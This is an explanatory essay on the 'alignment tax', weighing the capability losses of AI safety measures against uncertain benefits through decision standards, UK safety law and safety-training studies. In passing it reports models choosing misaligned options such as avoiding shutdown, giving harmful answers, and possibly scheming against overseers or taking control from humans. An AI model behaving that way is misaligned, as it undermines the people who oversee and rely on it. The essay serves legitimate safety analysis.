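# When a safety measure makes an AI model slightly less capable: how a safety-focused developer should decide

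## The question and its terms

Some of the measures that companies use to make their large AI models safer also make the models a little less capable, slower, more expensive to run or later to market. Researchers often call this loss an "alignment tax" or a "safety tax". With every new model, a developer has to decide how much of the loss to accept, and usually nobody knows how much safety the measure adds.

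Suppose a team is training a model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of general writing. In post-training, the shorter stages that follow, the team shapes how the model answers, which instructions it follows and which requests it refuses. A researcher proposes a change to the post-training data that she thinks will make the model less likely to deceive its users. The team tries the change on a copy of the model and runs its benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. The score falls from 81 to 80. The copy does somewhat better on the team's safety tests, but those tests are artificial, and nobody can tell whether the model would behave differently in real use. Should the team keep the change?

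A one-point loss looks negligible, and few users would notice it. But a developer may consider dozens of such proposals. If ten of them lower the score by a point each and the losses add up, the score falls from 81 to 71, and customers will notice. Some of the ten may also do nothing for safety, in which case the company has made its model less capable for no benefit and may have relaxed other precautions because it believed the measures worked. Rejecting proposals has risks too. A benchmark point has limited value, while the harm from a deceptive model in wide use could be very large, so even a modest chance that the change works might justify losing a point. And a company that rejects every measure whose benefit it cannot prove will reject most of them.

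Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this choice in *Alignment Pretraining*. They added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of small language models. Before post-training, the share of test scenarios in which a model picked the misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the models' average score on seven benchmarks was 2 to 4 points lower than that of a model trained without the documents. The researchers judged that this loss gave no obvious reason to forgo the method. However, their models were well behind the most capable (frontier) models of the time, and each scenario was a single question with two possible answers. The effect of the same documents on a frontier model is unknown.

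### What a capability cost includes

A safety intervention is any change to a model's training, deployment or schedule that a developer makes to lower the chance or size of harm. Its capability cost is whatever it takes away. The narrowest way to define that cost is as a difference between two scores, which is what *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. Write $\Phi$ for the score on a set of evaluations $D$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the model after it. Then

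$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D).$$

A positive result is a loss, and a negative one means that safety training raised the score. The result depends heavily on $D$. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model that saw the invented documents throughout training lost 11 points on one reasoning benchmark and none on a test of instruction following. The average loss of about 4 points doesn't show this difference. Customers with different needs would therefore report quite different losses from the same intervention.

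A difference in scores also leaves out several kinds of loss. In an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, markovial and Dakara count developer time and extra computing power as well as lower performance. They describe two extremes, "No Tax" and "Max Tax". With "No Tax", a safe model performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With "Max Tax", making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness. They expect real cases to fall between the two.

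Within that range, it helps to distinguish four drawbacks: lost skill, refused requests, computing cost and delay. The alignment researcher Jan Leike made a similar list in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written in the early days of ChatGPT. He grouped lost skill and refusals under performance and added the cost of development. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

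Lost skill means the model has become worse at something for everyone who asks. A refusal problem affects fewer people, but more severely. A model can keep its full benchmark score and still be useless to a virologist whose legitimate questions it blocks. Each such block is a false positive, a harmless request stopped by a safety filter. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. Another reason to count refusals separately is that a developer can loosen a filter after release, whereas restoring a skill lost in training generally takes more training.

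Computing cost arises when a safeguard needs extra processing, for instance because a second model checks every answer. Leike also proposed it as a common unit for measuring lost skill. If a safer model needs T% more computing power at the time of use to regain its old performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (He put the tax for producing four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, since the model would have produced one of the four anyway.) Whether a given tax is acceptable depends largely on what the model is for. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but he could imagine accepting a tenfold or even a hundredfold computing cost for AI systems that do safety research and have no customers to lose.

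A safety measure can also delay a model without making the finished model less capable. Leike recalled that post-training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months once the company could reuse its data and code. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. A developer who counts both delay and lower benchmark scores as "some loss of capability" has not yet compared them, and it is hard to say how many benchmark points a six-week delay equals.

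### The benefit is what a measure adds

The safety benefit of an intervention is how much it reduces expected harm, given the safeguards already in place. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up across all possible harms.

How much a safety measure adds depends on the safeguards already in place. Suppose a model's filter stops 90 of 100 attempts to get dangerous help, and a new training method, tested alone, stops 80 of the same 100. The method can add at most 10, because only 10 attempts get past the filter. If its failures are unrelated to the filter's, it would stop 8 of those 10. If it fails on every attempt that gets past the filter, it would add nothing. A developer can't tell from the isolated test which of these cases applies.

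The invented documents about well-behaved AI show the same effect on a smaller scale. Before post-training, they lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points. Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap shrank to 25 points (34% without the documents, 9% with them) because these other safeguards prevented some of the same misaligned choices. That is still a large benefit on this test, and 25 is the fairer figure to compare with the lost benchmark points.

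### Why the cost is easier to see

A developer can measure a loss on a benchmark within days. With 10,000 questions and a score near 80%, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, and asking both versions of the model the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If the result is still unclear, the developer can add questions or repeat the run.

The benefit of a safety measure is often that a disaster does not happen, which is very hard to observe. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of a serious incident in a given year from 1% to 0.5%. Halving the risk is a considerable achievement, but a year without an incident is almost equally likely with the measure (99.5%) as without it (99%). An observer who began the year thinking there was a 50% chance that the measure worked would end an incident-free year at 50.1%. A developer also can't safely wait for evidence that the measure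 is needed, because that evidence would be a disaster.

When the team meets to decide, the person who opposes the safety measure can cite a measured loss of capability, while the person who favours it has to argue for its benefit without a figure. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on well-known failures of deployed AI systems, says that before a failure, companies find it easier to imagine a faster rival or an unnecessary precaution than the failure itself. Afterwards, it says, they probably wish they had taken the precaution, if only to avoid the bad publicity.

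The contrast is less clear than it sounds, for two reasons. First, small measured losses can be noise. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train each model several times, so they do not know how much of the 2 to 4 point loss a second run would have reproduced. Second, benchmarks do not measure the losses a company fears most. It may lose customers, or a less careful competitor may take the lead, which is the inaction risk of being cautious. Nobody can measure these losses in a few days, so people who object to a safety measure on these grounds are guessing, as are its supporters.

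Safety tests narrow the gap by measuring the benefit too. But a model that picks the right answer in a written scenario may act differently when it has real tools and a reason to misbehave. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in how researchers evaluate language models, notes that studies of the safety tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

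### Paying the cost or reducing it

*pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the spread of the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Christiano distinguished two responses. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual companies to bear it or by helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by finding safety methods that impose less of it or by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to make safe.

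*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from Anthropic, compared language models' scores with and without a long prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On a language test called Lambada, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, though changes in how the researchers formatted the questions had a far larger effect. The researchers added that stronger interventions might well reduce capability. These models are long obsolete, and a prompt is about the mildest intervention there is. The safety tax later had its own subsection in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*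 (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

Reducing the tax is the better response when it is possible, but the research takes time, and the team with the one-point loss has to decide about the method it has now.

### Who has promised to pay

A developer counts as safety-focused if it builds frontier models and says that reducing the risks of AI is its purpose or a main part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear example. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its founders told investors they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

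The same filing also shows that the promise has commercial limits. In it, the company warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus has to reassure investors, so perhaps we should not read too much into its tone, but a mission statement alone clearly does not determine how much a company will give up for safety.

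Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company that must name a public purpose in its founding document. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version of Anthropic's purpose, which was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. The company has since updated the wording. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight these three, so it doesn't help a director work out how much revenue, or how many benchmark points, a given fall in risk is worth.

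The law also gives directors wide discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and have not chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first court ruling on these duties came only on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over a financing deal unrelated to AI. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the judge dismissed the claims and read the quoted phrase as excluding only corporate waste. On that reading, the law would protect an informed and disinterested board whether it accepted the one-point loss or refused it.

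Few people could bring a challenge anyway, because only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $106.45 on 30 November 2026, $2 million is roughly 18,800 shares. The public bears much of the risk but cannot sue, because the directors owe it no duty on account of the public benefit. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit, using standards the board adopts. A board could include a rule for trading capability against safety in those standards, but it would first have to choose among rival rules that lead to different decisions in the one-point case.

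## Five standards for weighing a cost against an uncertain benefit

A developer could accept only the safety measures that don't reduce capability. It could accept those whose expected benefit outweighs the loss of capability. It could accept every measure except those whose loss of capability is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It could meet a fixed safety requirement regardless of how much capability it loses. Or it could limit how much capability it will give up, and choose the measures that improve safety most within that limit.

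An invented example helps to compare these five standards. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% risk that its next model will cause a disaster. A researcher proposes a measure with a 10% chance of working. If it works, it removes 5% of the risk, and if it doesn't, it removes none. Either way it takes away 1% of the model's value, meaning what the model is worth to the company and its users together. The expected fall in risk is

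$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.00005,$$

which is 0.005 percentage points. The risk goes from 1% to 0.995%. If 20,000 developers in the same position adopted the measure, they would prevent one disaster between them on average. Should this developer adopt it?

### Accepting only what costs nothing

Under the first standard, the developer rejects the measure because it makes the model slightly less capable. This standard is appealing because nobody has to estimate the benefit. A measure with no drawbacks is worth adopting however small its chance of working, and a company that adopts it loses no customers to a less careful rival. Such measures exist. Askell and colleagues, for example, tested a prompt of fourteen invented conversations that improved the coding scores of their two largest models.

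But a developer that followed this standard would also reject a measure that halved the risk of disaster and reduced the model's value by only a thousandth. That makes sense only if no gain in safety is worth any loss of capability, and a company that says it exists to reduce the risks of AI can hardly hold that view.

The standard is also harder to apply than it looks, because benchmark scores are noisy. A measure with no effect on capability will appear to lower the score about half the time, so the developer has to choose a loss small enough to ignore. Losses below that size can then add up without anyone checking what safety benefit the measures provided.

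### Comparing the expected benefit with the cost

The second standard is the ordinary rule of cost-benefit analysis. Write $p$ for the risk of disaster, $q$ for the chance that the measure works, $r$ for the share of the risk it then removes, and $D$ for how bad the disaster would be. Let $V$ be the model's value and $c$ the share of it that the measure costs. The developer accepts the measure if

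$$p\,q\,r\,D > c\,V, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{D}{V} > \frac{c}{p\,q\,r}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01 / 0.00005 = 200, so the measure breaks even if the disaster would be 200 times as bad as losing the model's whole value.

If the model is worth £5 billion, the disaster would have to be as bad as losing 200 times that amount, or £1 trillion, to justify the measure. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive values preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so £1 trillion corresponds to about 750,000 deaths. A developer should therefore accept the measure if it is worried about an engineered pandemic that kills millions, but refuse it if it is worried only about a cyberattack that does £50 billion of damage.

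The break-even point lets the developer judge only whether the harm is above or below 200 times the model's value, without needing a precise figure. It also helps people who disagree about the measure find out which inputs they disagree about.

Unfortunately, the answer is very sensitive to those inputs, as the following variations on the example show.

| What changes in the example | Break-even ratio of disaster to model value |
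|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 |
| The risk of disaster is 10% instead of 1% | 20 |
| The risk of disaster is 0.1% | 2,000 |
| The measure has a 50% chance of working | 40 |
| The measure has a 1% chance of working | 2,000 |
| The measure costs 0.1% of the model's value | 20 |

Two people can easily differ on more than one input. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and the chance of success at 50% gets a break-even ratio of 4, while someone who puts them at 0.1% and 1% gets 20,000. Neither could prove the other wrong with the evidence developers usually have, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the inputs. Teams may also be tempted to enter an unmeasured benefit as zero, which would take them back to accepting only measures that don't reduce capability.

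Inaction risk complicates the calculation further, because so far the lost 1% has counted only as a loss of value. Suppose the loss also helps a less careful rival, and so raises the risk of a disaster from someone else's model. If that risk rises by more than 0.005 percentage points, the measure increases the total risk. Even a rise from 2% to 2.005% would cancel the whole benefit.

It doesn't follow that small sacrifices of capability are usually dangerous. The fall of 0.005 points is already heavily discounted because the measure has only a 10% chance of working, and the argument about rivals should be discounted for doubt too. If there is a 10% chance that losing 1% of the model's value affects the race, the effect, when there is one, must exceed 0.05 points for the measure to make things worse on average. Whether such a small loss ever changes who leads is a question of fact, and a developer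 that invokes inaction risk should provide the same kind of estimate as the researcher who proposed the measure.

### Refusing only when the cost is grossly disproportionate

Joseph Edwards, a timberman in a British coal mine, was walking along an underground roadway when its side collapsed and killed him. The mine's owner, the National Coal Board, argued that the walls had seemed strong and that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because only some roadways needed support, and the Board had never compared the risk in them with the cost of removing it. An owner had to make that comparison before any accident, and could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice of money, time or trouble was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

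The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, still uses this test. It expects employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the fall in risk, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. For example, spending £1 million would clearly be disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

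HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis give some rules of thumb from nuclear regulation. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The checklist works through an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected benefit of preventing the casualties over that time is £9,283, so with a factor of ten the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

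The same factor of ten lowers the break-even ratio in the invented AI example from 200 to 20. For the £5 billion model, the risk of a disaster on the scale of 75,000 deaths would be enough to justify the measure, compared with 750,000 under the expected-value standard.

More importantly, gross disproportion shifts the burden of proof from the person who favours the measure, who seldom has a figure to offer, to the person who wants to refuse it. HSE also has a rule for uncertain inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, the cost must exceed the permitted multiple by at least that factor to be a convincing reason to refuse, unless the employer has already used the most cautious value. With a permitted multiple of ten, the cost would have to be about thirty times the estimated benefit.

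This rule may be too generous to safety measures when applied to frontier AI. The estimates in the invented example could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The developer could then refuse a measure only when its cost was 1,000 times the estimated benefit, so it would hardly ever refuse one. HSE doesn't intend that. It says in its guidance that employers don't have to adopt every control anyone can think of or keep raising their standards.

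In practice, though, standards tend to rise. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, concluded that ALARP sometimes forces risks lower and lower even when the benefit is negligible. The designers of one reactor, for example, added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two areas. The change was expensive and cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Companies often agree to such additions because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort.

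The Taskforce also criticised the industry for ignoring the risks of inaction. It calculated that one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point C could save up to 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by replacing gas, but regulators cannot take this into account when they decide on a particular safety measure. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank that wants to scrap ALARP, blames the regulators' incentives. Its paper *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* argues that a regulator takes the blame if an approved design goes wrong but faces no penalty for demanding another change. A safety team inside an AI company could be in a similar position if it had the power to demand measures but no responsibility for their drawbacks.

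39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary from a group of barristers, disputes that British nuclear regulation is too cautious. It argues that caution is a founding principle of a field in which failure could be catastrophic, and that calling it inefficiency lowers the standard of protection. The warning is fair, but it does little to defend the filters. A developer that adopts the gross disproportion standard needs some way to stop adding measures, and the cases in the Taskforce's review suggest that people under pressure to look careful won't stop on their own.

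Even the word "gross" is disputed. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered the test in Baker v Quantum, a case about hearing loss among factory workers. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, the court required disproportion between the risk and the measures, but not gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the judgment's description of the gross-disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". His law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a plain proportionality test to the Taskforce, which recommended essentially the same test.

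The UK government instead promised, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The wider reform has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were over 90 days late. An AI developer could adopt the presumption in favour of safety without waiting for a legal definition, but it would have to choose its own multiple of cost to benefit and write it down.

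### Meeting a fixed requirement whatever it costs

Some safety limits apply however expensive compliance would be. British law limits the radiation dose from nuclear work to 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for members of the public. More generally, HSE does not let employers use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Its framework treats the highest risks as unacceptable, applies the ALARP test of gross disproportion to those in the middle, and treats the lowest, which regulators stop pushing to reduce, as broadly acceptable.

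One argument for a fixed limit is fairness. Cost-benefit analysis can justify exposing some people to almost any danger, even without their consent, if others gain enough. A limit protects those people. It also protects the company from its own reasoning under pressure. A team that is two weeks from a release and losing customers may well underestimate the risk, but it will find it harder to explain away a numerical limit that the company published a year earlier.

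A fixed requirement is less helpful for deciding on a single small measure. Suppose that the developer in the example may not release a model with more than a 2% risk of disaster. Its model has a 1% risk, so it already complies and doesn't need the measure. If the maximum is 0.5%, the model fails with or without the measure. A reduction of 0.005 percentage points changes the outcome only if the model is almost exactly at the limit. The requirement determines whether the developer may release the model, and meeting it "whatever it costs" may mean giving up the model's whole value. It offers little guidance on how much further to reduce the risk once the model has passed.

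Someone also has to choose the number. Britain's nuclear regulator aims to keep the dose to anyone outside a nuclear site below 0.02 millisieverts a year. It got this target by taking a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable and dividing it by a 5% risk of death per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, or 135 times the target, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The Taskforce considers the target far too strict. The two disagree even though their field has an agreed unit, instruments that measure it and decades of health data. Developers have nothing comparable for the risk that a model causes a disaster.

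In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on reducing the risks of misaligned AI, discusses a legal limit of this type. It would bar any company from imposing more than a set yearly risk that AI systems take control from humans. He thinks the limit would work well in principle, because each company would look for the most efficient way to get below it. But he expects companies to impose risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly allow. If companies passed the test anyway, he would conclude that their risk assessments were wrong. He therefore thinks the dispute would be almost entirely about how to measure the risk. His estimate is high, and the essay doesn't explain how he reached it. But the worry applies at lower levels too, since a company that must prove a risk is below 1% has a strong incentive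 to find that it is.

### Spending a safety budget

Shlegeris's own model is closer to a budget. He assumes that a developer has to trade "safety" against "usefulness" and is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness. The result can then be made safer if researchers find measures that add more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or if someone gets the developer to accept a larger loss.

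Suppose that a developer will give up 3% of its model's value and has three measures to choose from. Monitoring costs 1% and removes 10% of the risk, filtering the training data costs 2% and removes 8%, and extra safety training costs 3% and removes 15%. The best choice is to combine monitoring and filtering, which removes about 17% if each measure works on the risk that the other leaves. With a budget of 4%, the developer could combine monitoring with the extra training and remove 23.5%. It could do the same on the original 3% if researchers found a way to reduce the cost of the extra training to 2%. (These numbers are invented as well.)

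The uncertain measure from the first example lowers capability by 1% and removes 0.5% of the risk in expectation. Monitoring removes twenty times as much risk for the same loss of capability. The uncertain measure therefore ranks last, even if the disaster would be bad enough for the measure to pass the expected-value test.

The developer can rank the measures this way without knowing how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. As long as all the measures address the same disaster, both quantities affect every measure equally, so they don't change the ranking. Under this standard, unlike the others, staff who disagree by a factor of a hundred about the danger of AI can still agree on what to do first.

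They will still disagree about the size of the budget, because that depends on the probability and the harm. If the developer keeps adding measures until the expected benefit of the last one only just matches what it gives up, it is in effect applying the expected-value standard. If it picks a round number, it may reject an excellent measure because it has already used up the budget, or adopt useless ones because it has some left.

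Shlegeris distinguishes two situations in which the model fits, one of which he calls the "rushed reasonable developer". This developer has the same values and beliefs about risk as the person who wants more safety, but something forces it to keep building. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. Here he sometimes defines safety as the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one, so usefulness means protection against inaction risk. He also suggests measuring usefulness as speed, so that a safety measure might set the developer back as much as a 20% slowdown of all its staff and computers would.

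If each further gain in capability matters less than the one before, a developer that is well ahead loses little by giving some up, so it should give up more for safety. Shlegeris adds that this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. A developer should also adjust its decision as it gets better evidence about a risk. If it learns that its models are more likely to be scheming (hiding their real aims from their overseers), it should accept more inaction risk to guard against that.

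The other situation is "limited political will", in which the developer cares less about the risks than some of the people who can influence it. Suppose several valuable employees could threaten to quit, and the company agrees to make safety changes up to a certain total cost, even though it doesn't share their reasons for wanting them. If the employees may choose the changes, they will pick the ones that improve safety the most within that budget.

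The "safety budget" model fails when the pressure comes from outsiders with other priorities. A company that wants to satisfy the public, a regulator or staff who have not thought much about the problem will choose the measures that satisfy them at the lowest cost, and these may do little for safety. An outside risk assessor has to persuade its own audience, so the company will work on whatever the assessor can explain to that audience. Lawmakers have to name particular measures in advance, choose ones that an inspector can verify, and get them past the company's lobbyists. Increasing the safety budget could then mean only more spending on appearances. Shlegeris recommends judging each proposal by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost to the company but also on how easy it is to explain and verify, and on who happens to like it.

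A safety-focused developer may be the rushed and reasonable sort, but it also has customers, investors, critics and regulators. If the safety team wins approval for a measure mainly because it will look good in a public report, the budget no longer works as Shlegeris's model assumes. He also admits that thinking from the company's side may have biased him towards small improvements that a developer will readily accept, and he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

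### How small decisions add up

A developer that judges measures one at a time can lose track of their combined effect. Ten independent measures that each remove 2% of the remaining capability leave $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, of what the model started with. Refusals add up too, though each one probably seems unimportant. If ten measures would each remove 5% of the remaining risk, adopting them all would leave $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the risk, so a developer that refuses them all passes up a reduction of about 40%.

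The 40% reduction in risk assumes that all ten measures work. If each has only a 10% chance of working, as in the first example, the ten together remove about 5% of the risk on average. The developer would still lose the full 18% of capability, because each measure reduces capability whether or not it works. Overlap between the measures would lower the benefit further, and it might reduce the capability loss too.

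This is a good reason to review measures as a group and to reopen old decisions when new safeguards arrive. It is also a reason to find out which of the ten measures work.

### When a trial is worth more than a verdict

Suppose that the disaster in the first example would be exactly 200 times as bad as losing the model. On average, the developer would then neither gain nor lose by adopting the measure. Now suppose that a perfect test could show whether the measure works. Nine times out of ten, the measure would fail the test and the developer would drop it at no further cost. If it passed, its benefit would be worth 10% of the model's value (5% of a 1% risk, times 200) for a cost of 1%, a net gain of 9%. Since this would happen a tenth of the time, the test is worth 0.9% of the model's value before subtracting its price, or £45 million for a £5 billion model.

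Real tests are worse than this, but even a mediocre one can be worth running. Suppose a measure that works passes the test 80% of the time, and a useless one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the measure works rises from 10% to 31%, and the break-even ratio drops from 200 to 65. After a failure, the chance falls to about 3%. If the developer adopts the measure only after a pass, the test is worth about 0.54% of the model's value, or £27 million. This applies only if the result could change the decision. If the disaster would be less than 20 times as bad as losing the model, the measure isn't worth adopting even if it works, so no test result should change the developer's mind.

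Trials make most sense when the developer can easily reverse the measure. The developer can switch a filter on for a month, count the false positives and the dangerous requests it stops, and then switch it off. A change to pretraining is much harder to undo, so the developer would do better to test it on a small model first, though the result may not carry over to a large one. A trial can't show whether a measure prevents a rare disaster, so the developer has to rely on indirect tests for that, such as simulated attacks.

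The developer also has to decide whether to keep the measure in place during the trial. If the measure is reversible and reduces capability only slightly, it should usually stay until the results arrive, because the capability loss is temporary and the harm to the public from leaving it out may be irreversible. But the developer might then never remove it. HSE permits employers to relax a control when good evidence shows that the risk is smaller than they thought, but the Taskforce found that people in one industry seldom argued for doing less. An AI company could avoid this by setting an end date at the start and specifying what result would lead it to drop the measure.

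### Who pays and who gets hurt

The calculations so far include all the harm from a disaster, whoever suffers it. A company that considers only its own finances will count much less. Suppose the company in the example is worth twice as much as the model. However bad the disaster is, the owners can lose at most twice the model's value, while the world loses 200 times that value. To the owners, a fall in risk of 0.00005 is therefore worth at most 0.01% of the model's value. The measure costs 1% of that value, so if the owners bear the whole cost, they pay at least a hundred times what the measure is worth to them, although it breaks even for society as a whole.

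The company doesn't bear the whole loss from a less capable model either. Users bear some of it, and the company feels their loss only through lower sales. Its decision depends on how its share of the total loss compares with its share of the harm the safety measure would prevent. If it would suffer 1% of the harm but bears half of the loss, it will refuse measures that are well worth having. When a disaster would mostly hurt strangers, the company's share of the harm is likely to be smaller than its share of the loss, so it will refuse too often. The Adam Smith Institute complains of the reverse problem with nuclear regulators, who bear some of the harm, as blame, but none of the cost of safety measures.

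HSE deals with this by telling employers what to count. An employer must include every reduction in risk to its workers, the public and the wider community, but only the costs it bears itself. It doesn't have to consider its reputation, share price or customers, though HSE notes that these often weigh heavily in decisions about safer technology. This method deliberately favours safety, and for AI it may favour it too much. When a filter blocks a virologist's legitimate question, much of the harm falls on the virologist and her patients, and HSE's method would leave that out.

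A developer that puts safety first can count the whole harm and the whole cost, including the parts that fall on others. It should write down its estimate of the harm. If the figure is close to what the company is worth, the company has probably counted only its own losses.

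## Safety training that lowers reasoning scores

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests, each followed by a refusal. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. They started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions. That training had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 41% to 63%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 17% to 60%.

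Huang and colleagues trained this model with five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the particular request before refusing.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
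|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 it had gained from reasoning training, so the model ended up worse at these tests than the original chat model. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and halved the harmful answers. With SafeChain, the model lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point by which harmful answers fell. Going on from SafeChain to DirectRefusal would lower accuracy by 0.79 points for each further point.

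Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what the harmful answers contain, and some are trivial. One of the paper's examples is a request for "the f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model found it after several hundred words of thought. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, and the researchers suggest this may be because its reasoning had deteriorated. A developer worried about biological weapons learns little from a score that gives this question the same weight as dangerous ones.

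The results also varied between models. DeepSeek32B, another reasoning model built on the same chat model, lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues point out that they trained their models only to imitate examples, without using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose two-stage process they were simplifying, used reinforcement learning in its second stage and tried to improve safety and reasoning together.

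### Why learning to refuse can weaken reasoning

The training that Huang and colleagues used could change every parameter in the model, including those that matter for mathematics. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that most of these changes are unnecessary. Each layer stores its parameters in grids of numbers called matrices. Any change to a matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and the rank of the change is the number of patterns it needs. Earlier research had suggested that refusing depends on one or a few patterns. But when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in the usual way, the effective rank of the change was about 40 to 100 in most layers. They think the extra changes interfere with reasoning.

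Their remedy is an existing technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

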